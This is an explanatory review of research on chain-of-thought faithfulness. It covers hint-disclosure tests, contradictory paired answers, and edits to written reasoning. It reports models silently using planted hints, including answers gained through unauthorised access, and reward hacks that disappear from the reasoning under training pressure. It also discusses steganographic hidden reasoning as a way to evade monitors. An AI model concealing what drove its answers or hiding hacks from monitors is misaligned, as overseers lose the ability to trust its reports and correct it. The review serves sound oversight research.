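# Can interpretability tools tell what caused a language model's answer from plausible text about it?

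## What the question asks and what happens when a model answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Most of the leading models now write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and researchers call this passage the *chain of thought*. It is sometimes a record of how the model reached its answer and sometimes only a convincing argument for an answer the model reached another way, and a reader may not be able to tell which. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, largely by reading and altering the numbers inside the network while it runs. Its tools offer a way to check a chain of thought against the process it seems to describe.

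### From prompt to token

Software first splits a prompt such as "4 + 7 =" into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn revises these lists. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one position in the text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the "=" sign it can bring in what earlier layers have worked out about the "4" and the "7". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, transforming what it finds there and often retrieving stored facts. Both parts add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer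 $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list from the initial look-up and $h'_k$ is the stream once layer $k$'s attention has written to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or swap one contribution and let the rest of the network run on as usual. Much of interpretability rests on that.

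After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix $W_U$. This gives a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad z = W_U h_L$$

Suppose "11" scores 6, "12" scores 3, "10" scores 2, and every other token scores low enough to ignore. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

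A chain of thought can affect the answer only because of that loop. Once the model has written "7 + 3 = 10", those tokens become input, and attention at later positions can draw on them. But attention can also draw on the question directly, and the activations at a written token's position can carry a lot of information besides the word itself. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes this result among several reasons to doubt the text. Extra tokens, even meaningless ones, give the network more positions to compute in.

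### Computation and likely text

People often ask whether a language model really reasons or only produces likely text. Quanta's article quotes researchers on both sides. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that the model does something closer to "approximate retrieval" from its training data, and that the chain of thought works like words a person mumbles to jog their memory. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that the reasoning text improves results but says it doesn't necessarily match what happens inside the model.

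This is a real disagreement, but likelihood is the wrong thing to hang it on. Every token comes from a distribution that the network computed, so every token is both a product of computation and a more or less likely completion. A network that adds 4 and 7 and a network that memorised the sum will both put most of the probability on "11". The same goes for a sentence such as "I carried the one". A model might write it because something like a carry took place in its activations, or because sentences of that kind tend to follow sums in the training text. The sentence is a likely completion in both cases, and only in one of them does it depend on a carry. What Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about is which computation produced the distribution, and experiments can get some grip on that if the question is narrow enough. Three versions of it are:

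1. Did the written steps help cause the answer? If they did, changing a step should sometimes change the answer.
2. Did something that the reasoning never mentions cause it? Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt, for instance, and check whether the reasoning admits to it.
3. When a model describes its own state, does the description depend on that state? If a model reports that it is unsure, altering whatever stands for uncertainty in its activations should alter the report.

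The answers to these questions can differ. A model may use every step it writes and still rely on a hint that it leaves out. It may also describe its uncertainty correctly just because questions of that type are usually hard, even if the description doesn't draw on anything about the current run.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the two terms that the field uses for this distinction. An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to readers and convinces them, and *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Plausibility can be measured by asking readers, but measuring faithfulness requires evidence about the model, and as the paper points out, nobody has a set of true explanations to compare against. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, "the first option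 is usually right in these exercises, so A" could be faithful but unconvincing. Both plausible and faithful explanations can accompany right or wrong answers.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human writing, and then on human ratings, makes models good at explanations that people find convincing. Newer reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which often rewards a correct final answer whether or not the written steps produced it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts this training gives models any incentive to produce faithful chains of thought. A convincing chain is therefore weak evidence of a faithful one, though none of this shows that a particular chain is unfaithful.

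A person's written reasoning can also differ from what caused their answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7. The person may simply recall 11 and then write down steps such as 7 + 3 = 10 and 10 + 1 = 11. The steps are correct, and they justify the answer because a reader who doubted it could check them, but they did not produce it. If the person had mistakenly written 7 + 3 = 9, they would most likely still have given 11 as the answer. For 204 + 597, the same person probably has no stored answer and needs the intermediate sums. Each step then both gives a reason for the next and causes it, so an early mistake would carry through to the total.

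Steps of the 4 + 7 kind are *post-hoc rationalisation*, which is written reasoning that justifies an answer already settled by other means. Such reasoning need not be deceptive. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* gives the example of an excellent maths student who knows an exam answer on sight and writes out the derivation anyway. The derivation can mislead a reader who uses it to predict how the student would behave on a different question, or who relies on it to reveal a bad reason for the answer.

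Kang and colleagues point out that a written step can accurately describe a model's computation without helping to cause its answer, if the network carried out the same step internally and the text only reports it. So an experiment in which the answer stays the same after a step is removed shows that the answer did not need the written step, at least in that experiment, but does not show whether the step matched the internal computation.

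### Routes from question to answer

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used diagrams to represent the difference between 4 + 7 and 204 + 597. They split problem solving into the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer, and asked which of these causes which. Three of the possible causal arrangements matter most.

| Route | Edit the reasoning, keep the instruction | Alter the instruction, keep the reasoning |
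|---|---|---|
| Instruction → reasoning → answer ("causal chain") | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Instruction → answer, with the reasoning as a by-product ("common cause") | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Both at once ("full connection") | Answer changes | Answer changes |

In a fourth arrangement, isolation, neither change has any effect, and Bao and colleagues set it aside. They edited the reasoning by replacing digits at random or swapping in a correct worked solution. They altered the instruction by rewording the task around the question or adding a false suggestion about the answer, but left the question itself unchanged.

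On long additions, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, got 78.2% right with its own reasoning in place and 76.4% with random digits in that reasoning. Correct worked solutions did not help it either, so the written sums were a by-product. A false suggestion in the instruction, however, cut accuracy to 22.8%. On school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, random digits cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the false suggestion made no difference. In multiplication, both the reasoning and the instruction seemed to affect the answer. The model is long out of date, and we can infer little about current models from these figures, but the lesson about method still holds. Whether the chain of thought matters depends on the task as well as the model, and someone who tested only the word problems would have drawn the wrong conclusion about addition. The diagrams are also coarse. Bao and colleagues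 drew an arrow wherever an effect was statistically significant, so an arrow shows that an effect exists but not how large it is.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) explains why checking that the reasoning supports the answer is not enough without also editing the reasoning. In one of its tasks, a model marks a student's answer by filling in a rubric of six to eight true-or-false entries and then gives a score. The score may match the rubric because the model added up the entries, or because it judged the student's answer directly and the two judgements happened to agree. Flipping some of the entries separates these cases, because only a model that relies on the rubric will change the score to fit. The paper therefore measures consistency before and after the flips, and treats a large drop as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

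*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the same logic to individual reasoning steps. It calls a step "true-thinking" if it has a real causal effect on the model's answer and "decorative-thinking" if it has next to none. *CASE* (2026) uses training to strengthen the link from reasoning to answer and suppress the direct route from question to answer. It acknowledges that in natural language it is difficult to make an answer depend on the reasoning alone. The question is usually still in the model's context when it answers, so it can affect the answer directly.

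### The basic tools

Editing text treats the network as a closed box. To look inside, researchers use a handful of methods that recur throughout the field.

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in activation space that responds to a recognisable concept, such as a colour or a refusal. Single neurons rarely work as features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also ask for a causal link, meaning that raising or lowering the feature moves the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. Attribution graphs are built from features and estimate how they influence one another as the model produces a single token.

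A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model will answer A or B. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If a probe does well on examples that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the property.

*Patching* replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. If a run on "4 + 7" receives an activation from a run on "4 + 8" and the output moves from 11 towards 12, that activation carried information about the sum that the rest of the network used.

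*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $v$ represents a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A shift in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the output. Strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, whereas patching uses a value that the model produced on a real input.

### Three grades of evidence

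Interpretability tools can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that information is *present* in the activations, that *changing* it changes the answer, and that the model *used* it in the ordinary run, without interference. A lot of confusion comes from treating a weaker claim as a stronger one.

A probe alone can show that a model contains some information, but not whether the model used it to answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a language model had picked the wrong value from a set of candidates, a linear probe on the final layer could still recover the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines features in a task where a model judges statements true or false. It ranks the same features by how heavily a probe weights them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice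 between "True" and "False". Some features rank high on both counts, but many of those the probe weights heavily appear to be readouts, which carry information relevant to the choice without driving it.

A failed probe doesn't rule out a cause either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes, then probed and patched it. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the positions of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at those positions, yet patching a single shape from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture could change the count from one to two. This was a small vision model tested on toy pictures, but like most language models, it is a transformer.

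Patching and steering reach the middle grade, showing that a change in one part of the model makes a difference in another. It is harder to infer from this what the model ordinarily uses, because interventions can mislead in both directions. Networks have redundant pathways, so removing information may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally relies on it. Barez and colleagues warn against reading unchanged performance as proof of disuse. Conversely, Kang and colleagues point to work by Makelov and others in which manipulating a representation that ordinarily does little activated a dormant pathway and changed the output.

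An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how an intervention can alter the mechanism under study. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". When they changed the second 511 to 611, the next sum used 611 in only 21.1% of cases. When they repeated the edit but forced the model to keep the attention patterns it had on other, unedited problems, the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns from edited problems it was 14.7%, so freezing attention did not by itself cause the increase. It seems that the model detects the discrepancy and shifts its attention away from the altered number, so the plain edit mostly measured how the model handles an apparent typo rather than how much it normally relies on the written number. Consistent with this, when they changed both copies of 511 to 611, the next sum used 611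 every time, even though 111 + 400 = 611 is false.

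## Changing the question and checking what the written reasoning admits

When Kang and colleagues changed the 511 inside a chain of thought, the edit disturbed the process they wanted to study. Researchers can avoid this by changing the question instead and letting the model write its reasoning without interference. They then know one influence on the answer, because they put it in the question, and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

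### The paired-prompt test

Suppose a model picks D on a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks the question again and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the added sentence probably made the difference. Over a large set of questions, the procedure goes like this:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
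3. Keep only the questions where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the hint.

The result is a fraction:

$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the chain of thought mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

If 100 answers move to the hinted option and 25 of their chains of thought mention the hint, $F$ is 25%. Papers usually call this number the model's faithfulness, though it only measures how often the chains mention one influence.

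Some answers would have moved anyway. Models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and even irrelevant extra text can tip a close decision. If the hint played no part in a switch, there was nothing to disclose, and counting that switch makes $F$ too low. Moves to an option that is neither the original answer nor the hinted one give an idea of how common such accidents are. With $n$ options, there are $n-2$ of these. Say the model moves to the hinted option on a share $p$ of the questions and to one of the others on a share $q$. If chance moves spread evenly over the options, about $q/(n-2)$ of the questions moved to the hinted option by chance. The share of switches that the hint really caused, and the corrected rate, are then

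$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}, \qquad F_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left(\frac{F}{\alpha},\, 1\right)$$

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 500 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 100 answers change to the hinted option and 20 change to one of the two remaining options. Those 20 changes average 10 per option, so chance would also move about 10 answers to the hinted option, leaving about 90 changes that the hint caused. If 25 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 25 out of 90, or 27.8%.

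The correction is rough. If the hint names the model's second choice, the model will switch to it by chance more often than to the other options, and the correction will be too small. Asking the unhinted question many times would give a better estimate. Even a good estimate applies only to the whole set, because it can't identify which of the 100 switches happened by chance.

It can be hard to decide whether a chain "mentions" a hint. For example, a model may bring up the professor's opinion only at the end, to check a conclusion it had reached without that opinion. Most studies have a second language model judge this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was that a person had suggested the answer, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, on a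 scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences in disclosure rates between studies therefore mean very little.

### From few-shot patterns to reasoning models

The design goes back to *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). One of its hints was a pattern in the several worked examples that began the prompt. The researchers reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A), then checked whether the model would argue for (A) on a new question where (A) was wrong. In tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, hints of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

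Turpin and colleagues chose influences that an explanation was very unlikely to mention, so they could detect unfaithful explanations just by comparing answers, without working out what each explanation implied for other questions. They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model that ignores the planted pattern may still leave out other influences. They also noticed, though they didn't report it in the paper, that the model often reasoned normally until near the end, then added a caveat or made a mistake that led to the favoured option.

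In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the test with six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as the professor's opinion, a visual pattern, or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others were more worrying. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, was given the answer, and could choose whether to use it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 did so in 39%. On the group of prompts that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of such cases and R1 in 19%.

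The chains that hid the hint were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, which suggests that models weren't leaving it out to keep their reasoning short. Chen and colleagues also found signs that models disclosed the hint less often on harder questions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty may account for some of the difference in length. Building a case for an answer that came from the hint may also take more words.

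They point out that their questions weren't hard enough for the models to need a chain of thought. If a model can solve a task only by writing out its reasoning, it may have to show what it relied on.

### The same test on newer models

Both of those models date from early 2025, and researchers have since run similar tests on newer ones. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

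So disclosure rates depend on the model, the hints and the judge, and low disclosure isn't a fixed property of reasoning models. Across the models Young tested, disclosure was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion but 35.5% for hints that encouraged the model to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Barez and colleagues cite a separate test by Chua and Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 39% in the Anthropic study.

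Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers that users read. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress it in their output. But the answers may omit the hint simply because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. A keyword search also counts hints that the model considered and rejected.

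Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, brought the test closer to how people use AI agents. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters of opinion, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of what the user thought. The evidence was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the user's preference ("implicit"). They put the same wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, the step in which an agent fetches information from another program.

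Gema and colleagues required the chain of thought to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so a mention alone didn't count. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence was implicit than when it was explicit, and less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models don't seem to have failed to understand the evidence. When they showed 11 of the models the material on its own, each identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

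They also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any record of the decision:

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{rate of following the preference} \times (1 - \text{disclosure rate})$$

The silent adoption rate matters because a model with a low disclosure rate can still do little harm if it rarely follows the planted preference. If a model follows the preference in half of the cases and discloses this in 40% of those, silent adoption is 30% of all cases.

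To limit chance effects, Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but this doesn't settle whether the evidence caused each answer. Pooled over the models, between 43% and 58% of the remaining answers followed the planted preference. Each scenario appears in two versions, one for each side, so a model that took a side regardless of the evidence would also match the planted preference about half the time. The evidence may therefore not have affected the answer in some of the silent cases. The gap between user and tool is harder to explain this way because the text was the same in both.

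Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models, though on Qwen 3.5 it narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for evidence in the user's message. Both 2026 studies used open-weight models, so their figures don't transfer to the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

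### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from the influences it meets in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no planted hints. They asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?". The two questions have opposite answers, so a model that says No to both must be wrong on one of them.

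In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered No. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered No. Each argument looks reasonable on its own. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

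An occasional contradiction could just be noise, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a pattern. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same kind (for instance, which of two films came out later), the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
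- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so most weren't flukes. Besides switching arguments, models often changed the facts. A model might give a film one release date when asked a question and a different date when asked the reverse, with each date supporting the answer it was leaning towards.

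R1's 0.37% and its 39% disclosure rate in the Anthropic study have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that R1 is almost always faithful without planted hints. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority where any lean towards Yes or No made too little difference to notice. A low rate in the table can mean that a model has little bias on these questions, and it doesn't show how often the model would mention a bias that did affect its answer.

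The cause is also in some doubt. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the pattern to post-hoc rationalisation of a lean towards Yes or No. But the order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to the answer. The written steps could then have produced each answer, even though the reasoning is inconsistent between the two questions. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They describe their measure as behavioural, and say that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for the written reasoning to match the model's internal computation.

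### Omission and falsehood

Researchers disagree about what these results show about chains of thought in general. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes of the answer. A chain that leaves out a decisive hint fails the last condition, however good its steps are. They conclude that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They would still use them to communicate with users, but want researchers to check them with causal tests. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as an interpretability technique.

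Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false. A network computes many things in parallel, so any account in ordinary sentences must omit most of them. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains failed the test. Then they applied other tests to the failed chains, including replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis to see if the answer changed. In some models, more than half of these chains passed at least one test of whether their content mattered.

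They also looked at what happens when a model gets several attempts. If a model produced $n$ chains that led to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of $k$ chains includes at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4b at $k = 16$, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model that was truly hiding the hint would not start to mention it when given more attempts, so much of the silence is better explained as incompleteness. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference.

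This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. So the score at $k = 16$ can be high even when 90% of chains never mention the hint, and the formula can't show whether those chains are incomplete or misleading. A person using the model normally reads only one chain. The result does show that the model can mention the professor's hint, and the flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest that it hardly ever mentions those.

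Their other argument is stronger. They used a method that separates the direct effect of a hint from its effect through the written reasoning, and found that hints could influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues had distinguished the explanation a model writes from whatever made it write that explanation. Both are part of the reason for the answer, but a reader sees only the explanation. A hint may lead the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments may then lead it to answer C. In that case the written steps helped cause the answer, but they don't reveal why the model was arguing for C.

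The test keeps only cases where the answer changed when the hint appeared. Unless the answer switched by chance, a chain that doesn't mention the hint therefore leaves out something that affected the answer. Someone who relied on that chain to predict the model's answer to the original question, without the hint, would usually predict wrongly. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the chain false, but the omission is still a serious failure for a person checking whether a model used stolen information.

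Showing that written reasoning is false takes separate evidence from showing that it leaves something out. Barez and colleagues describe a case where a model wrote that the hypotenuse of a triangle was 16, then used the correct length of 13 in later steps without acknowledging the correction. Arcuschin's conflicting film dates are also false statements, but about the films. Whether they misdescribe the model's computation depends on whether the model recalled the wrong date and reasoned from it or chose the date to fit its answer, and we can't tell which happened from the questions alone.

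### How training changes what a model discloses

Training can change how often a model discloses an influence on its answer without changing the influence itself. Chen and colleagues first tried to increase disclosure by training an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers. They hoped that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also reveal more in it. The disclosure rate initially rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively.

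In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model, based only on its choice of answer, for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This is a form of *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. It often justified the wrong answer instead. In one example, a medical question asked what increases cancer risk, a hint pointed to fish, and the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

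Direct pressure on the reasoning can make the problem worse. If training penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run where training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the text would have concluded that the model was improving, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent.

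The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other runs. But in a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline.

Models seem to have little control over the form of their reasoning when simply asked to change it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested 13 models, and the frontier models among them followed instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought. That makes deliberate concealment less likely for now, but it doesn't protect against what happened in Google's run, where the model needed no instruction to hide anything. OpenAI warns that direct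 training pressure on chains of thought could make them harder to monitor even if models remain bad at controlling them on request.

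## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

The direct way to find out whether a model's answer depends on the written steps in its chain of thought is to edit the steps and see if the answer changes. Checking whether the steps mention every hint doesn't show whether they affected the answer.

### Four edits

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most three to six sentences long, and edited them in four ways.

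| Edit | Procedure | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Keep only the first few sentences, then ask for the answer | If the answer matches the one after the full chain, the missing sentences weren't needed |
| Inserting a mistake | Replace one sentence with a false version and let the model continue from there | If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its written steps |
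| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening sentences and let the model continue | If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information |
| Filler | Replace the whole chain with rows of dots | If accuracy rises above the level without reasoning, extra computation helps even when the text has no content |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. So its answer depended on the written figure, at least after the edit.

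The paraphrasing model was not given the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. It reworded only the opening because the last sentences of a chain almost always state the answer, and the first model could have copied it from there. The same problem affects any test of dependence. If a chain ends with "so the answer is D", the final answer may depend only on that sentence and not on the earlier reasoning.

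Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two edits with a score called the area over the curve. Let $m_k$ be the share of cases where the answer after $k$ sentences matches the answer after all $n$. If we plot $m_k$ against the fraction of the chain that the model has seen, the area above the line is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_{k-1}+m_k}{2}$$

A score of 0 means the answer was the same at every point, even with no reasoning. If a four-sentence chain gives matches of 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% with zero to four sentences included, the score is 0.35. For inserted mistakes, the horizontal axis shows the position of the mistake.

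### Differences between tasks and models

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

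The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. How often it changed answers wasn't very closely related to how much it improved accuracy. The logic questions had the second-highest rate of changed answers in the table, even though reasoning barely improved accuracy on them, so it must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

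Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, which was evidence that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Filler didn't improve accuracy, which was evidence that the model needed more than the extra computation that a longer text allows.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate set of addition problems of controlled difficulty, dependence fell as the models got bigger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because stronger models can answer more of the questions without writing anything down. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same relationship between ability and dependence on the text has appeared again in 2026.

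Later work has applied the same kind of edit to single steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step or its context, then makes the model answer at that point and checks whether it still gives the answer it reached after the full chain. (Forced early answers of this kind are also a standard comparison for probes.)

### Dependence and faithfulness

These tests are often described as measuring faithfulness, which assumes that a chain of thought is faithful if the answer depends on it. The tests check whether the answer is a function of the written reasoning alone. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer.

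Written reasoning can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the text might accurately report work the network had already done internally. Lanham and colleagues also accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

Showing that the answer depends on the text doesn't show that the stated reason caused it, because the answer may depend on the text in a way that a reader can't see. Suppose the text argues for A because of B, but its wording also encodes a different reason, C, which the model later decodes and uses to answer A. Any edit that destroys the code would change the answer, even though B didn't cause it. Hidden codes of this kind are called *steganography*, and the paraphrasing edit tests for them.

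Dependence can also mislead without any code, as when a hint affects the answer through an argument that never mentions it.

nostalgebraist also objects to inserted mistakes, using a thought experiment. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you announce that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes you begin the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and releases you just before the last word. You would probably say "French". By the experimenter's standard you have been unfaithful to your own reasoning, but you never believed that reasoning, and the "faithful" answer would have been a lie. A model that knows the right answer is in a similar position when a researcher puts a false sentence into its chain of thought. Larger models know more answers, so they would look less faithful on this test even if they had become no worse at explaining themselves.

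I think this objection is right about inserted mistakes, but it is weaker against cutting the reasoning short, which adds no false statements to what the model wrote.

On the easiest science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer without any written reasoning. That result still holds, but it shows only that the model didn't need the text, which may have been accurate anyway.

The post compares the problem to one inside the network, where later components sometimes compensate for a researcher's change to an earlier one. Researchers treat this "self-repair" as a nuisance and don't conclude that the altered component was deceptive. nostalgebraist thinks they should treat chains of thought the same way, as an imperfect but unusually readable source of evidence, but expect real concealment if training rewards it.

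### Editing a three-digit sum

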